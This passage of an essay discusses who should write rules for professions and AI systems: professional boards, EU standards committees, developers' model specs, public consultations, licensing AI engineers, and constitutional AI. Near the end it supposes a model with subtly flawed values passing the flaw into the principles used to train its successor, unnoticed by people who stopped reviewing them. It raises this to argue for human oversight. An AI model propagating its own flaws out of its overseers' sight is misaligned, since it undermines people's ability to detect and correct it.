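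A recruiter may know that accountants who return after four years away need an extra two months to catch up. That fact is useful to whoever writes the rule on career breaks, but it doesn't settle whether the employer or a returning carer should bear the cost of those two months, and a recruiter's job doesn't make her an authority on that question.

### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

Professions have sometimes used their rules to keep competitors out. In the 2000s, beauty salons in North Carolina began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. The state's dental board, six of whose eight members were practising dentists, sent the whiteners dozens of letters ordering them to stop. Dentists had made most of the complaints behind the letters, and many complaints were about low prices rather than harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that such a board is not immune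 from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Sharma (2025) describes other problems with professional self-regulation. Some licensing laws require a doctor for tasks that don't need one, which makes care harder to get. State medical boards often lack the staff and money to monitor doctors, and Sharma quotes a description of professional discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated." She also blames doctors for inviting legislatures to write medical standards into law, where they went out of date and patients could not challenge them in court.

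The AMA has a similar conflict of interest with AI. In the statement that calls clinicians uniquely qualified, it also asks the government to limit physicians' liability for AI errors. This year, one of its sections considered a resolution proposing a model law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In November, the association announced a policy against licensing AI as a physician in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* The policy may be right, since the evidence on AI prescribing is still thin. But doctors should not have the final say on licensing their competitors, any more than dentists should on teeth whitening.

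A profession can also mistake its values for scientific findings. Sharma presents the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders as a model of careful rule-making, because thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing draft criteria and inviting public comment. But earlier editions listed homosexuality as a disorder. The association removed it in 1973, after new research and years of protest by gay activists outside the profession, who had seen an error that many psychiatrists missed. In a referendum the next year, 58% of the members who voted supported the change.

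Sharma replies that horror stories about licensing do not show that it usually does harm. Even its critics accept that it can help when customers cannot judge quality, as they often can't with medicine and AI. Her remedies include putting more outsiders on licensing boards and giving enforcement to a separate agency, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards. These are good ideas because they keep the experts' knowledge and reduce their power to protect themselves.

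### Who writes the rules now

| Who | What they write | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional boards and societies | Licensing conditions, codes of conduct, clinical guidelines | Mostly members of the profession |
| Legislatures | Rights, duties and bans | Elected representatives |
| European standards bodies | Technical standards for meeting the AI Act | Expert committees, with many members from industry |
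| Developers | Principles for how their models behave | The company, at any time |

Legislatures and courts are best suited to choosing openly between values. European insurers used to charge young men more than young women for car insurance because young men have more accidents. In 2011 the EU's highest court ended this practice on grounds of equal treatment. The question was whether insurers should be allowed to use the actuaries' figures, so nobody had to show that the figures were wrong.

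Laws on AI often leave this kind of choice to someone else. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias and reduce it, but it doesn't specify a measure of fairness. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the detailed standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, authorities will presume that developers who follow it comply with the parts of the Act it covers. A technical committee could therefore decide whether false-alarm rates have to be equal.

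Outsiders have little influence on these committees. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the main AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, has asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

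The Commission also wants standards sooner. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports on an October proposal to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four and make it easier for smaller firms to take part. The proposal would also clarify when the EU can use "common specifications" in place of unfinished standards. The Commission adopts these specifications itself, so using them would give the choice to an institution that answers to the European Parliament. A shorter process could also give patients' groups and trade unions less chance to read a long technical draft and object.

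AI developers write the rules that reach the most people. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in 2024. Anthropic published a list of principles for its model Claude in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer document that it calls a constitution. A doctor or recruiter who uses one of these models relies partly on rules that her profession did not write.

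Publishing a company's promises about a model lets outsiders check the model's behaviour against them, but doesn't let outsiders enforce them. Sharma is sceptical of voluntary rules in general. She points out that the safety commitments AI companies made at the White House in 2023 set no objective standard for judging them.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They used Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote and finds statements that different groups support. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a list of principles and trained a model on them.

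About half of the ideas on the public's list matched Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list performed about as well on language and math tests as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. So ordinary people can write usable rules. But Anthropic's team still decided whom to invite, which statements to merge or leave out, and how to turn them into training material.

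Seeking consensus also tends to leave out the hardest questions. Sharma cites a Polis report in which 56% of participants agreed that AI should prioritise marginalised communities, 25% disagreed and 18% were uncertain. Nearly everyone would vote for "the AI should be fair", but a developer couldn't work out from that whether to equalise false-alarm rates.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers and compared their views with the Model Spec. The participants were consulted, but OpenAI decided what to change. It revised some passages and declined or postponed other changes.

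In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to decide what fairness should mean for a credit-scoring system, with a researcher guiding them through the steps. Each person chose which characteristics to protect, which fairness measure to use for each one, and how much inequality to accept. Participants wanted to protect many more characteristics than the law does, used different measures for different characteristics, and set stricter limits on inequality than experts usually do. Some invented their own measures. Luo and colleagues report that experts have proposed 109 measures but often apply the same one to every characteristic.

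The study's 26 participants are too few to represent the public, and they took the role of loan applicants, so they had little reason to worry about a lender's losses. But the study shows that people can discuss such choices sensibly when someone explains them. It also suggests that experts who choose alone may choose something the people affected would reject.

### Licensing the engineers

Sharma proposes making AI engineering a profession like medicine. Anyone who builds AI products for sale would need a licence, while academic researchers and most open-source contributors would not. A board of experts and members of the public would decide who counts as an AI engineer. The profession would write detailed technical and ethical standards and could suspend or expel engineers who broke them. People harmed by careless engineering could sue the engineers for malpractice.

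Sharma gives the example of the hundreds of AI tools that developers built in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Reviewers found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested them, and concluded that none was ready for patients, although some hospitals were already using them. An engineer who could lose her licence might have refused to release such a tool, and her employer could not have had an unlicensed engineer release it instead. In the Fordham University interview *Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma imagines a Hippocratic oath for AI*, Sharma compares engineers to accountants, who are supposed to protect the public as well as the company that pays them.

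The weakest part of the plan is the standard of care. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) notes that scholars who want AI builders to owe the public special duties do not agree on what those duties are. Courts might then fall back on common practice, so an engineer who skipped a bias test that most engineers skip might not be negligent. Judge Hand saw the same problem with the tugboats. Choi prefers strict liability for now. Later, courts could apply ordinary negligence where experts agree on basic standards, and a malpractice standard where the work depends on professional discretion.

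A licence would also not settle the dispute over COMPAS. A licensed engineer could build a score with equal false-alarm rates across groups or one whose high-risk label means the same thing for every group. Sharma thinks people are unlikely to agree on a definition of fairness soon. Her proposal is therefore better at preventing careless work than at choosing between values, though preventing another set of useless pandemic tools would be valuable.

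### Rules that AI systems draft and apply

AI systems already apply written rules during training. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, which works in two stages:

1. A model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers in light of a written principle and rewrites them. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices are used as feedback in further training.

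People still judged which answers were helpful, but AI replaced them in judging which were harmful. The researchers wrote the 16 principles themselves and admitted choosing them rather informally. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google found that people liked summaries from a model trained on AI feedback about as much as those from one trained on human feedback.

AI can also help to draft rules. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The councillor who proposed it revealed this only afterwards. He should have told his colleagues, but the ordinance was short, they could read and repeal it, and its authority came from their vote.

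In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more ambitious experiment. Their AI system read the opinions of small groups of people in the UK on divisive political questions and drafted statements that each group might accept. Participants decided whether the statements represented their views, and they preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

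AI is also useful for finding gaps in rules. In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues used AI to generate more than 300,000 situations in which two reasonable principles conflict, then tested 12 leading models on them. The models differed sharply in more than 70,000 of them, and many of the disagreements pointed to places where developers' published rules were vague or contradicted each other. Anthropic also asks its Claude models for comments on their constitution and uses Claude to produce training material from it.

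The developers still choose the principles and can reject the AI's suggestions, but they have less control when a principle is vague. If a company tells an AI system to make its hiring tool "fair", and the system decides to equalise selection rates rather than error rates, the system has made the most important choice. The company would keep control by requiring the system to list such choices and explain who gains and loses from each.

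There is good reason to let AI systems draft rules, since they might write better ones than people do. An AI system could read every complaint and test each draft on thousands of invented cases, and it would have no career to protect. But people who have to live under a rule should be able to change it, even if they sometimes change it for the worse. Human review also matters for safety. If a model with a subtle flaw in its values wrote the principles for training the next model, it could pass the flaw on, and people who had stopped reviewing the principles would be less likely to notice.

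Humans can keep authority over an AI system without setting every number. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, but they can change the banks' goals or take the power back. Similarly, patients and doctors could agree on a target for missed cancers, and an AI system could adjust a hospital tool's cut-off each month to meet it.

Reviewing rules is also much more practical than reviewing 380 rejections. If an AI system drafted ten rules for the ranking tool, the recruiter could review them in two afternoons, spending most of an hour on each. The company could also invite a lawyer, a statistician and a few people who had taken career breaks to read them with her.
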